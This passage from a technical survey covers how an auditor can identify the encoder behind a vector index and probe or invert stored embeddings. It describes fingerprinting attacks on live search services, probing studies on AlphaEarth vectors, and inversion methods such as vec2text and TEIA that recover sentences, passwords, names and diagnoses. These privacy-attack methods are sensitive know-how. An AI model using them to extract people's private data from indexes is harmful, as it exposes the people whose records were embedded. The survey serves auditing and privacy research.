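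The author rebuilt the process that converts sound into vectors and compared the new vectors with the old ones. The lowest cosine similarity between an old vector and its rebuilt counterpart was 0.9999998, and the ratio of the two totals matched to within 0.0000003. This fidelity test, which was impossible for the vibration data, almost rules out a loading fault.

With a working pipeline, the author could also swap the encoder and keep everything else the same:

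| Encoder | Ratio between the two experiments |
|---|---|
| Aether | 1.411 |
| ImageNet | 1.361 |
| Random weights, three versions | 1.480–1.503 |

All three untrained encoders gave a larger ratio than Aether did, so the difference between the experiments doesn't depend on Aether's training, and Sanchez-Andreu withdrew that explanation too. Three random networks are enough to refute the claim that the difference appears only with Aether, but too few to show how random networks behave in general. Sanchez-Andreu recommends at least 30 for a follow-up. Untrained encoders are also a useful control when an auditor trains probes on an index.

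The acoustic audit also found that the names of the two data files were swapped relative to the physical experiments. Correcting the names changed none of the vectors or ratios, so no measurement of the vectors could have revealed the mistake. An auditor needs records to catch an error like this, and the author found this one by comparing the file names with a published description of the experiments.

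### Identifying an encoder through a live search service

A different group of methods identifies an encoder from its search results. They suit an auditor who can send queries to a working search service but can't see its vectors. Raelijohn and colleagues call their version an embedding inference attack. The attacker sends a query to the service and notes which documents come back, in any order. The attacker then runs the same query through each candidate encoder on a copy of the same documents, and compares the two sets using the Jaccard index:

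J = (number of documents in both sets) / (number of documents in either set)

If the service returns documents {1, 2, 3} and a candidate returns {1, 2, 4}, the sets share two of four distinct documents, so their Jaccard similarity J is 0.5. The right encoder should give J = 1 for every query, so the attacker eliminates any candidate with a lower J on any query and continues until one remains.

Raelijohn and colleagues tested 13 encoders, treating each in turn as the hidden one. Of 7,433 questions that a language model wrote about the documents, 1,249 could separate all the candidates when the service returned three documents, and 4,547 could when it returned five. An attacker who picked questions at random usually needed only a few. Strange inputs worked even better. All 11 strings of random characters they tried separated the candidates, as did 11 instructions such as "Short answer only".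 These figures are counts of queries that separated the candidates, not an accuracy rate.

The method assumes that the attacker has the service's documents and that the hidden encoder is one of the candidates. Eliminating a candidate after a single mismatch is risky because the service may split its documents into passages differently from the attacker's copy, which could change the results even with the right encoder. The experiments didn't test this. Services can defend themselves by hiding weak matches. When the service returned only documents with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, none of the strange inputs worked, and the number of useful questions fell from 1,249 to 580.

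Garra, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *The TellTail of Embeddings*, drop the assumption that the hidden encoder is among the candidates. They tested 53 encoders but gave the attacker only 19 of them. For the other 34, the correct answer was "unknown". When the service shows its results, their system, TellTail, also needs no copy of the service's documents. It collects the passages the service returns and uses them as a small test collection for the candidates.

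TellTail's simplest version sends 20 ordinary queries and accepts a candidate only if it reproduces every result. A variant asks all 20 about one topic, so that many passages are plausible answers and encoders are more likely to rank different passages first. The most elaborate version writes separate queries for each candidate. It takes a harmless question and adds 30 tokens chosen so that this candidate, and ideally no other, retrieves an unrelated passage. If the service shows only a written answer, the added tokens steer the search towards a topic, Harry Potter, rather than a single passage, and the attacker checks whether the answer is about that topic.

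| What the service shows | Type of query | Queries sent | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top two or more passages, in order | Ordinary | 20 | 100% |
| Top three passages, unordered | Single topic | 20 | 69.8% |
| Top three passages, unordered | Written for each candidate | 400 | 94.3% |
| Written answer only | Written for each candidate | 190 | 92.5% |
| Written answer from OpenWebUI, an existing application | Written for each candidate | 190 | 83.0% |

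These percentages are a little less impressive than they look, because an attacker who always answered "unknown" would be right 34 times out of 53 (64%). A stricter test is how many of the 19 known encoders TellTail can name without misidentifying an unknown one. With the single-topic queries and ten passages visible, it named all 19. With the queries written for each candidate and only the top passage visible, it named 58%, or 100% if two misidentifications were allowed. One of those two was mistaking nomic-v1 for its close relative nomic-v1.5, so an auditor should be more confident about an encoder's family than about its exact version.

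### What carries over to a static file

An auditor with a file of vectors can't send new queries to the missing encoder, so the specially written queries don't help. Comparing search results still works if the auditor has the source documents and can run candidate encoders. Each stored vector can serve as a query. The auditor finds its ten nearest neighbours in the index, embeds the same documents with a candidate encoder, and finds the ten nearest neighbours again. The Jaccard similarity between the two sets of neighbours, averaged over many documents, measures how well the candidate fits the index.

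If the stored vectors are intact, it is simpler to compare them directly with the candidate's output. Neighbour lists are more useful when someone has rotated the vectors, since rotation doesn't change the lists. The lists should also distinguish well between encoders. Raelijohn and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by Caspari and colleagues, in which even encoders with similar vectors often returned largely different top-ten lists. Heavy compression would reorder the neighbours even for the right encoder, so the auditor should then look for a candidate that fits clearly better than the rest rather than a perfect match.

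If the encoder that produced the index no longer exists, this method can only rule out other encoders. That can still be useful, for example when a seller claims the index came from an encoder the auditor can run.

An auditor with vectors-only access has no text to embed with the candidate encoders. The closest published method is from Rottach and colleagues, who describe a whole collection of vectors by a "signature" of 15 kinds of measurement, including how many dimensions the vectors effectively use, how evenly they fill the space and how tightly they cluster. Unlike most methods of comparing encoders, signatures don't require two encoders to have embedded the same documents.

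Rottach and colleagues computed 891 signatures from 27 encoders and 11 public text collections, with three random samples for each combination. They then trained a classifier to identify which encoder or encoder family had produced a collection of vectors that was new to the classifier. The full signature distinguished encoders more accurately than single measurements such as average similarity, and encoders from the same family tended to have similar signatures. The team also tried to predict an encoder's architecture from its signature, which could help with commercial encoders whose design is secret.

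This is encouraging, but an auditor would face a harder problem. The classifier can only choose among encoders it was trained on, so it will misidentify any other encoder unless the auditor adds an "unknown" option. An index's content also affects its signature, and a private collection of medical letters may not resemble any of the 11 public ones. A small index is less of a concern, since three of the 11 collections held fewer than 10,000 documents.

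The signature method has a big advantage when an encoder has been lost, because the example vectors it needs from each candidate can be old ones. If another organisation kept an index that it knows came from the retired encoder, the auditor can compare the two indexes' signatures without running the encoder. Signed provenance records would make such reference indexes much easier to trust.

A stricter test could, in principle, identify an encoder from a single vector. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) show in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* that a language model's raw scores for the next word lie on the surface of a high-dimensional ellipse, whose shape depends on the model's final layers. They tested four open models and found that each model's outputs were several orders of magnitude closer to its own ellipse than to any other. The check requires the parameters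 of the final layers but not the input text.

Stored embeddings are less likely to have such a precise shape. Many encoders average the vectors of all the words in a text, and an average of points on an ellipse generally falls inside it. Scaling these averages to length 1 then puts every encoder's vectors on the same sphere. If an ellipse remains, an auditor without the final layers would have to work out its shape from the vectors. Finlayson and colleagues did this for a tiny model with 64 internal dimensions, but the computing time grows with the sixth power of that number, so 768 dimensions would take about three million times as long.

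The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) finds that methods for recognising a model from its internal vectors typically require at least partial access to the model, which an auditor with only the index doesn't have. Measurements that need only the vectors are easy to fake, since anyone can rescale vectors to a chosen norm or rotate them to hide a rogue coordinate. These measurements are most reliable for catching honest mistakes, such as a checkpoint that failed to load.

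## Probing an index with labelled items

To learn what the source items contain, an auditor needs labels for some of them. Measuring the stored vectors can narrow down which encoder produced them, but it doesn't reveal the items' content. Suppose the owner of an index of a million documents hands over the text of 5,000. The auditor can label which of these mention a medical condition, train a probe to predict that label from the vector, and run the probe on the other 995,000 vectors. This doesn't require the encoder, because the index already contains all the vectors.

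Belinkov traces probing to two studies from 2015, which trained classifiers on word vectors to predict properties such as grammar and meaning. Researchers have argued ever since about what a successful probe proves, and much of that argument also applies to audits.

### The steps of a probing study

The auditor starts by defining the property and labelling some items, either by reading them or by matching their identifiers to another dataset. The definition matters because the probe will learn whatever predicts the labels. If a reviewer marks every letter from a hospital as "medical", the probe may learn to recognise hospital letterheads.

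Next, the auditor divides the labelled items into a training set, a validation set for choosing settings, and a test set to use once at the end. The auditor should keep all passages from one report, or all of one client's letters, in the same set. Splitting at random is usually a mistake because passages from one report have similar vectors, so a probe can classify a test passage correctly from its neighbours in the training set without learning anything general about medical text.

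A linear probe is a sensible first choice. For a numerical property y, ridge regression predicts w · z + b from the vector z, and chooses the weights w and the constant b to minimise

Σ (y − w · z − b)² + λ|w|²

The second term penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise its training items. This matters when the probe has almost as many weights as training examples, as it does with 3,072-coordinate vectors and 4,000 labels. For a yes/no property, logistic regression turns the same weighted sum into a probability.

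The auditor then compares the probe with simpler ways of predicting the label. If 12% of the documents are medical, a program that always answers "no" is right 88% of the time. A probe that uses only document length might do even better. Finally, the auditor runs the probe on the test set and uses the cross-entropy to calculate the lower bound on information described earlier. For numerical properties, most studies report R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

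### Control tasks

A probe with many adjustable weights may succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the vectors of ELMo, a language model that gives every word in a sentence its own vector. They then assigned each distinct word one of the same 45 tags at random, so that "dog" might be tagged as a preposition wherever it appeared, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict these random tags. No rule of grammar predicts a random tag, so a probe can only succeed by identifying the word and remembering its tag.

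Hewitt and Liang call this a control task. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 on the random ones, so its extra capacity went almost entirely into memorising. On the harder task of finding which other word each word depends on grammatically, a large network scored slightly higher on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). Shrinking the network helped, but dropout, a popular remedy that switches off random parts of a network during training, did not do so reliably.

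Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points versus 26.0).

Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to apply control tasks to properties of whole sentences. The same difficulty arises with an index of documents. A word such as "dog" occurs many times in a collection, but most documents occur only once, so a probe cannot learn a document's random label in training and use it in the test. An auditor can label groups instead, for example by giving each client a random label and putting different letters from the same client in the training and test sets. If the probe predicts the random labels well, it can recognise clients from their vectors, and it may be finding "medical" letters by recognising clinics. Testing on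 clients absent from training removes that shortcut.

### Do control tasks isolate the probe?

Hewitt and Liang assume that success on random tags comes from the probe alone. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this assumption by running a control task on the language model GPT-2 and on a copy with randomly reset weights. If only the probe mattered, its accuracy on the random tags should have been about the same for both models.

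| Method | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, trained GPT-2 | Real tags, reset GPT-2 | Random tags, reset GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |
| Network probe | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |

Accuracy on the random tags fell for every method when the weights were reset, so that accuracy depends on the vectors as well as the probe. The third method, prompting, uses a learned prefix to make the language model itself predict the tags. It had the worst selectivity of the three, with a gap of only 19.8 points, but did best in the reset-model comparison because on reset GPT-2 it barely beat always guessing the most common tag (12.6%). An auditor without the encoder can't use prompting, but the result also undermines selectivity as a measure of the two ordinary probes.

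Li and colleagues' objection is persuasive. A probe can learn a word's random tag only if the vector makes the word easy to identify, and training a language model seems to produce such vectors. Hewitt and Liang themselves suggest that word identity is easier to read from ELMo's first layer, which would explain that layer's lower selectivity.

In 2020, Pimentel and colleagues proposed a different control, which applies a function to the vectors and measures how much information about the property is lost. Belinkov reports that Zhu and Rudzicz later found this criterion almost equivalent to Hewitt and Liang's, both in theory and in experiments. A control task is still a useful warning that a probe can recognise groups, but the auditor shouldn't treat selectivity as a measure of the probe alone.

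### Random features and description length

The reset model in that experiment is a random-feature baseline. A linear probe on reset GPT-2 was right 38.8% of the time, three times as often as always guessing the most common tag, although the model had learned nothing. The untrained networks in the acoustic audit also produced vectors with useful structure.

An auditor who claims that training taught the encoder to represent medical conditions needs to show that probes do clearly worse on vectors from an untrained encoder. This baseline is irrelevant to the narrower claim that medical conditions can be read from the index, because a patient whose illness is exposed has lost privacy even if an untrained encoder's vectors would expose it too. The baseline also requires source items and an architecture to imitate, which an auditor may not have.

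Voita and Titov proposed another measure in 2020, description length, which takes account of how hard a property is to extract. Belinkov describes it as the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the vectors. One way to compute it is to send the labels in batches and retrain the probe after each batch. The receiver can retrain the probe on the same labels, so the sender needs bits only for what the current probe fails to predict.

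Suppose an auditor has 1,000 documents and two balanced yes/no properties. The first 100 labels take 1 bit each to encode for either property. For "is a contract", the next 100 take 0.7 bits each, the next 200 take 0.5 and the last 600 take 0.4, for a total description length of 510 bits. For "names a person", the same three batches take 1.0, 0.9 and 0.6 bits per label, for a total of 740. After training on all 1,000 labels, both probes might reach the same cross-entropy on new documents, but the description lengths would still show that names took more examples to learn. An auditor with only 200 labels would have detected contracts and missed names, even though a probe could recover both from the vectors with more labels.

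### What a successful probe licenses

Belinkov's main reservation is that researchers train the probe separately from the original model. The probe's success shows that the vectors correlate with a property, but not that the model uses the property for its own task. Researchers who want to explain a model's behaviour therefore need further experiments, such as altering its internal vectors and observing what changes.

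This matters less in an audit for undisclosed content. If a probe can pick out documents about medical conditions, the index exposes them whether or not its search rankings depend on that information. Belinkov also cites work with Ravichander and Hovy in which they trained models on data where a property didn't help with the task, and probes could sometimes still predict it. An owner's assurance that an encoder didn't need ethnicity for its task is therefore poor evidence that the embeddings don't contain it.

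The auditor can still misdescribe what a probe found, because the probe may detect something that only correlates with the label. A probe for medical conditions may instead detect hospital stationery. The auditor can check by testing the probe on hospital invoices that mention no condition and on private letters that do.

### AlphaEarth: published vectors and public labels

The best public case of probing without an encoder comes from satellite mapping. *AlphaEarth Foundations* (Brown, Kazmierski and colleagues, 2025) introduced a Google encoder for observations of the Earth. Google released precomputed vectors for the whole globe at 10-metre resolution, according to *Building Frictionless Geospatial AI* (2025), a post from the geospatial data organisation CNG. Each vector has 64 coordinates and summarises one year of observations of one small square of land.

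Every vector comes with a place and a year, so anyone can label it from a rainfall record, an elevation map or a survey of farms. Outsiders therefore have paired access without Google's help. The studies below all used vectors that Google had published, and none ran the encoder.

Hugging Face hosts a model card for a model called *AlphaEarthFoundations*, which links to Google's paper. The name alone doesn't establish that this model's weights produced Google's vectors, so anyone relying on the model should first check that it reproduces a few of them.

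Rahman (2026), in *Physically Interpretable AlphaEarth Foundation Model Embeddings Enable LLM-Based Land Surface Intelligence*, collected 12.1 million vectors by sampling the mainland United States at points about 2.75 kilometres apart, with one vector per point for each year from 2017 to 2023. He labelled the vectors with 26 environmental variables and trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict each variable. R² was above 0.9 for 12 of the 26, including air temperature (0.97), elevation (0.96) and NDVI, a measure of how green the land is (0.94). A transformer, a larger neural network that predicted all 26 variables at once, did better on every variable and raised R² for annual rainfall from 0.83 to 0.92.

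The vectors also carry information about where people live. A random forest predicted night-time lights from them with an R² of 0.58 and population density with an R² of 0.56, both lower than for temperature.

*Assessing the Physical Interpretability of AlphaEarth Foundation Embeddings* (El Moussaoui, El Hachimi and colleagues, 2026) lists elevation data and the ERA5-Land climate dataset among AlphaEarth's sources. Rahman took his labels for soil moisture, runoff and evapotranspiration from ERA5-Land, so those probes partly recover data that went into building the vectors, which makes their results less surprising. They are a useful check on the method because an auditor knows that the information was available to the encoder, but they are an easier test than finding something undisclosed.

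### Labels for single coordinates

Rahman compiled his results into a dictionary that lists the variable each of the 64 coordinates tracks most closely. He measured this partly by Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1. Coordinate A57 had a correlation of 0.78 with annual rainfall, and A40 had the same correlation with daytime land temperature.

The dictionary is much weaker evidence than the probes. Spearman correlation and the random forest gave the same main variable for only 11 of the 64 coordinates, and there was no coordinate for which all three methods gave the same one, despite the abstract's claim that the strongest relationships converge across all three. A57 also correlates with leaf area (0.76) and elevation (−0.70), so "the rainfall coordinate" is at best a loose description.

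Benavides-Martínez, Arias and colleagues (2026), in *What on Earth Is AlphaEarth?*, looked instead for coordinates that distinguish types of land cover. They ran more than 130,000 experiments around the world. In each one, they selected a rectangle of land, trained a classifier to separate one of 11 cover types from the rest, and ranked the coordinates by their importance to the classifier. They retrained it on the top coordinate, then the top two, and so on up to 30, and counted how many it needed to reach 98% of its performance with all 64.

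Water needed two coordinates, mangroves four and built-up land five. Shrubland and moss needed 12. This shows that a few coordinates are enough, but doesn't show that the others lack the information. If an owner deleted the two best "water" coordinates before publishing an index, water might be just as easy to find from the remaining 62.

Benavides-Martínez and colleagues sort the coordinates into a hierarchy, from specialists that help identify one cover type to generalists that help with four or more. They stress that these roles depend on the task and on the 98% threshold. Their labels come from the European Space Agency's WorldCover map, which the agency makes from Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 images. AlphaEarth also uses both satellites, so the labels are only partly independent of its training data, although the paper describes them as independent.

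The two dictionaries are hard to compare because Google numbers the coordinates from A00 to A63, while Benavides-Martínez and colleagues number them from A01 to A64. Their A57 is presumably Google's A56, so an auditor who merged the two lists by coordinate name would attach the wrong meanings to most coordinates.

### Nearby places in the training and test sets

Places close together tend to be alike, a pattern known as spatial autocorrelation. If an auditor splits map pixels at random, a test pixel may lie next to a training pixel with nearly the same vector and rainfall, so the probe can score well by repeating the training pixel's value. Rahman's pooled data had a further risk, since each location could appear seven times, once per year. A random split could test the probe on a hill whose elevation was already in the training data, paired with another year's vector.

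Rahman controlled for both problems by dividing the country into blocks of 2° by 2°, about 220 kilometres from north to south, and assigning each block entirely to either training or testing. The transformer's R² fell by an average of only 0.017, with the largest drop, 0.083, for runoff and a drop of 0.002 for elevation. The random forest's R² fell by an average of 0.009, but he ran that test on only ten of the 26 variables.

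This is good evidence that the main results aren't an artefact of nearby samples. However, the test covers only one country, and a point at the edge of a test block can have training points a few kilometres away. El Moussaoui and colleagues cite an earlier study in which AlphaEarth identified irrigation much less well in a new region.

The other studies do less to separate training and test locations. Benavides-Martínez and colleagues divided the pixels 75/25 within each rectangle, so their training and test pixels came from the same small area. Their accuracy figures are therefore optimistic for a new area, though this matters less for their comparison of coordinates. El Moussaoui and colleagues tested their classifiers by holding out one field at a time and by dividing fields into five groups with similar mixtures of labels. Both procedures allow neighbouring fields to be split between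 training and test data.

### A direction that works in one place may fail in another

A linear probe's weights point in a direction, along which the predicted property increases. Rahman, Barrett and Last (2026), in *Characterizing AlphaEarth Embedding Geometry for Agentic Environmental Reasoning*, asked whether that direction is the same everywhere. They began by measuring how many dimensions the vectors effectively use, with the participation ratio:

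PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

Here λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal axis. The ratio would be 64 if the variance were equal along all axes and 1 if it all lay along one. It was 13.3, so AlphaEarth's 64-coordinate vectors vary mainly along far fewer than 64 directions.

They then trained ridge probes on the whole country and on the 100 nearest neighbours of each of 500 locations. The cosine similarity between the local and national directions averaged 0.14 for rainfall, 0.21 for temperature and 0.36 for elevation, compared with 0.10 for random directions. Moving a vector along a "wetter" direction and retrieving the nearest real location didn't reliably find a wetter place that was otherwise similar. Ordinary nearest-neighbour search worked much better and usually returned places with similar environments.

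Rahman and colleagues conclude that the space is curved and that concept directions rotate across it, but they acknowledge that local probes may simply reflect local conditions. Some of the disagreement could also be noise, because each local probe estimated 64 weights from only 100 neighbouring points. The national probes also fitted well, with an R² of 0.84 for rainfall and 0.98 for elevation, so a single direction can describe most of the variation in either variable across the country.

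Auditors should draw labelled items from the whole index. A probe trained only on the legal department's documents may find a direction that separates medical text from other text there but is of little use for doing so among the engineering reports.

Across the AlphaEarth studies, probes can recover broad physical properties from the full vector, often with linear methods. There is much less support for the idea that single coordinates have fixed meanings. For example, Rahman describes A48 as encoding vegetation structure in his American data, whereas El Moussaoui and colleagues single out A49 for its link to vegetation in Morocco.

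### Why a failed probe proves little

El Moussaoui and colleagues used field surveys from six farming regions of Morocco. They probed the vectors for 272 summaries of satellite measurements, such as a field's average greenness and the month when it was greenest. They tried ridge regression and random forests and kept the better result.

Averages were easy to recover, with a median R² of about 0.9, but the timing of the peak was hard to recover, with a median of 0.20. Ridge regression was the better probe for 30 of the 32 averages in the main analysis. El Moussaoui and colleagues infer that AlphaEarth retains the general state of the land much better than the timing of seasonal changes.

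That may be right, but the way the labels were defined is another possible explanation. The peak was the highest of 36 monthly values over three years, whereas an AlphaEarth vector summarises one year. If a field was greenest in a different year, the vector was unlikely to show when. Probing for the greenest month within the vector's year would be a fairer test.

Rahman's weakest results raise similar doubts. R² was only 0.30 for aspect, the compass direction a slope faces. But he extracted the vectors at a scale of 1 kilometre, although Google publishes them at 10 metres, and a square kilometre of hills contains slopes that face every way. Aspect is also an angle, so an ordinary regression treats slopes at 359° and 1° as 358° apart, although both face almost due north. Predicting the sine and cosine instead would avoid that problem.

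Before concluding from a failed probe that the vectors lack a property, an auditor should check whether the same probe can find a comparable property that they are known to contain. The auditor should also train the probe on a quarter, half and all of the labels. If its performance is still rising between half and all of them, it might succeed with more labels.

### Properties nobody labelled

A probe can only detect a property that someone thought to label. In more than 130,000 land-cover experiments, Benavides-Martínez and colleagues found no role for 21 of AlphaEarth's 64 coordinates. Those coordinates may help to predict climate, building types or something nobody has tested. Similarly, an auditor who probes an index for names, addresses and medical conditions will not learn whether it contains trade secrets.

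A sparse autoencoder can suggest properties to look for. It is a small neural network that learns to rebuild each vector from a few entries in a long list of directions, and it can be trained on the stored vectors without labels or the encoder. From a vector z it computes a list of non-negative activations h, most of them zero, and uses them to produce a reconstruction ẑ. Training minimises

|z − ẑ|² + λ Σ hᵢ

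The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps the activations few and small. An index with 768 coordinates might yield several thousand directions, each active for a small fraction of the items.

The auditor still needs source items or labels to find out what a direction means. With paired access, the auditor can read the items that activate it most strongly, form a guess such as "employment disputes", and test the guess on other items. With vectors-only access, the auditor can use the autoencoder to learn that a group of vectors has something in common, but not what it is.

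The autoencoder can also miss rare content. If 1,000 vectors in a million contain a property, ignoring it adds very little to the total reconstruction error, so training puts little pressure on the network to reserve a direction for it. Failing to find a feature with the autoencoder therefore doesn't prove that the property is absent, just as a failed probe doesn't.

### Rare properties and false alarms

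Rarity also means that even an accurate probe can flag mostly false positives. Suppose 1,000 documents in an index of a million contain medical records. A probe that flags 90% of these documents (its recall) and 1% of the others (its false-positive rate) would flag 900 documents correctly and 9,990 incorrectly.

| | Number in the index | Flagged by the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Medical records | 1,000 | 900 |
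| Other documents | 999,000 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,890 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flagged documents are medical records, so the precision is about 8%. The test set may not have revealed this, because on 100 medical records and 100 other documents the same probe would flag about 90 of the records and 1 of the others, for a precision of 99%. Overall accuracy is also misleading, because the probe is correct for about 99.0% of the index, while labelling every document "not a medical record" would be correct for about 99.9%.

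The flagged list is still useful if the auditor can obtain the source documents. Reading all 10,890 would uncover 900 medical records, whereas reading the same number at random would uncover about 11. To reach a precision of 50%, the auditor would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 0.09% without losing recall. To be 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.09%, the auditor would need to test the probe on about 3,300 non-medical documents, even if it flagged none of them.

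Without the source documents, the auditor might try to estimate the number of medical records from the number of flags. The correction is

share of medical records = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

With the figures above, this gives 0.1%, or 1,000 documents, which is correct. But if the auditor had measured the false-positive rate as 0.9% instead of 1%, the estimate would be about 2,100. An index with no medical records would still produce around 10,000 flags, so the count alone is poor evidence that an index contains medical records.

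Errors in such totals can be large even for common properties, such as tree cover. El Moussaoui and colleagues mapped about 1,000 square kilometres of Morocco twice with the same classifier, using AlphaEarth vectors for one map and ordinary satellite reflectance for the other. The two maps were 85% and 86% accurate on the reference fields, but tree cover was 29.8% of the area in the AlphaEarth map and 14.6% in the reflectance map.

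## Reconstructing source content from vectors

Inversion could turn up content that nobody thought to probe for, such as a patient's name in an index of supposed product reviews. In some published experiments it has recovered whole sentences word for word, but most of those experiments relied on the encoder, often both to make text-vector pairs for training and to test guesses during the inversion. An auditor with enough stored pairs can train without the encoder, but nothing in the index can replace it for testing guesses.

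### Guessing with the encoder's help

The best-known method is vec2text, which Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*. Given a stored vector e and an encoder f, vec2text searches for the text x that maximises cos(f(x), e).

There are far too many possible texts to try them all, so vec2text makes a guess and improves it. A language model trained on millions of text-vector pairs produces a first guess from the stored vector, and the encoder embeds that guess. A second model, the corrector, takes the guess, its vector, the stored vector and the difference between the two vectors, and produces a revised text. Embedding and correction then repeat, for up to 50 rounds in the main experiments. The strongest version keeps several candidates in each round, choosing those whose vectors are closest to the stored one.

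One example is a sentence about the German painter Nabo Gass, born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. The first guess had his name right but gave his birth as 11 August 1974 in Erlangen, and its vector had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the stored one. By the fourth round, the guess matched the original text exactly and the similarity was 1.00.

Vec2text exactly recovered 92.0% of 32-token passages from embeddings made with the GTR-base encoder. With OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, it exactly recovered 60.9% of passages of that length, but only 8.0% of passages that averaged 81 tokens. It also recovered 89% of the full names in short clinical notes. These were fake names that earlier researchers had inserted in place of the removed ones.

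Without the encoder, an auditor cannot embed the guess. Morris and colleagues measured the effect by training another corrector that never received the vectors of its own guesses. After 50 rounds with one candidate per round, the normal corrector recovered 52.0% of passages exactly, and the other recovered 4.2%. In the clinical notes, the first guess contained the correct full name 10.8% of the time.

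Without the encoder, the auditor also cannot confirm a guess by embedding it and comparing the result with the stored vector. If a short guess produced the same vector, it would almost certainly be the original text, since Morris and colleagues found no evidence that different texts shared a vector. Without this check, a fluent but wrong reconstruction can look as convincing as a correct one.

### Replications and newer query-based methods

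Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, repeated these experiments with the published vec2text checkpoints. They recovered 94.0% of the GTR passages exactly, slightly more than the original study. For ada-002 at 32 tokens, they recovered 4.8%, compared with 60.9% in the original study. They used a checkpoint trained on texts of up to 128 tokens because the original team had never released the one trained for 32, and they suspect this caused the drop. On the longer passages, the same checkpoint matched the original result (8.1% against 8.0%). An auditor who trains an inverter should therefore use pairs about as long as the items being audited.

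The ada-002 inverter also recovered 36% of easy passwords, 22% of medium ones and 4% of hard ones. A language model is very unlikely to guess a string like "tribon1399", one of the medium examples, without help from the vector, so even these modest rates are good evidence that the vectors contain the characters themselves as well as a general meaning.

On one text collection, rounding the vectors to 8 bits made the text much harder to reconstruct without affecting search quality. The reconstructions' BLEU score, which measures overlapping sequences of words, fell from 59.1 to 19.0. However, the model reconstructing the text had been trained on unrounded vectors, and one trained on rounded vectors might do better.

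In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained vec2text for two newer commercial encoders and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters, with at most five rounds of correction. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, it recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions, 24.5% of general instructions and 9.8% of short pieces of code, ignoring capitalisation and stray spaces.

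The health-related texts were short prompts, not clinical records, and often used stock phrasing such as "What are the symptoms of". Elaasar and Lopes acknowledge that they ran no tests with shuffled vectors or without vectors, so they can't separate what came from the vector from what the inverter had already learned about common questions. An inverter without the vector would rarely produce the exact question, so the vectors must have helped. But the inverter may have needed little more than the name of a disease from the vector, and 47.4% is a poor guide to how much of a real medical record someone could recover.

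Two recent methods avoid training on pairs but depend even more on queries, because they can't test candidate texts without the hidden encoder. As Raelijohn and colleagues describe them, ZSInvert uses a language model to propose texts and keeps refining those whose vectors are closest to the target. Zero2Text also generates candidates, and uses the hidden encoder's responses to learn a map from a local encoder's space to the hidden encoder's space.

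### Imitating the missing encoder

Morris and colleagues suggested that future work might train an imitation encoder to reduce the number of queries. *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (Huang, Tsai and colleagues, 2024) uses one to avoid queries altogether. Its method, TEIA, needs only leaked text-embedding pairs, so an auditor with paired access could use it.

Their surrogate encoder s is a public encoder followed by a small trainable layer, which gives the output the same number of coordinates as the missing encoder's vectors. Training mainly aims to bring s(x) close to the stored vector f(x) for each leaked text x, and to make the cosine similarity between any two surrogate vectors match that between the corresponding stored vectors. A classifier also learns to distinguish surrogate vectors from real ones, and the surrogate is penalised for differences the classifier can detect.

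The surrogate can then embed any number of outside texts to create extra text-vector pairs for training a decoder, which turns vectors back into text. The comparison method trains the same kind of decoder on the leaked pairs alone.

Huang and colleagues score the results with Rouge-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has L words, the original has n and the reconstruction has m, the usual formula is

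Rouge-L = 2PR / (P + R), where P = L/m and R = L/n

Suppose the original is "the patient has severe asthma and takes steroids" and the reconstruction is "the patient has severe diabetes and takes insulin". Six of the eight words match in order, so Rouge-L is 0.75, even though the illness and the drug are both wrong. An auditor looking for personal data should therefore count correct names, dates and diagnoses separately.

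With 8,000 pairs from ada-002 and sentences from QNLI, a collection drawn from Wikipedia, the surrogate raised Rouge-L by 55%, from 0.1433 to 0.2226. Most of the wording is still wrong at that score. Scores were lower on news articles, which had the longest sentences, at 0.06 without the surrogate and 0.13 with it.

Huang and colleagues also compared the surrogate with an ideal version that used the real encoder to embed the outside texts. The surrogate reached about half the ideal version's performance with 2,000 pairs and over 70% with 8,000, and matched it with 16,000. The choice of public encoder made little difference, which is encouraging for an auditor who doesn't know which encoder is missing.

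Huang and colleagues' results are far better on clinical notes than on Wikipedia sentences, but an auditor should be cautious about them. With 4,000 leaked pairs, the method reportedly recovered 99% of patients' ages and 79% of diseases. The published examples match the source notes almost word for word, except for one or two synonyms such as "woman" for "female". Huang and colleagues had enlarged their training data with altered copies of the leaked texts, and their prompt asking a language model to make such copies includes a two-word constraint. The examples look like what a decoder would produce if its training data had included altered copies of the test notes, or of nearly identical notes. The paper doesn't show that this happened, but it would explain the better clinical results.

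### Aligning two spaces with a few pairs

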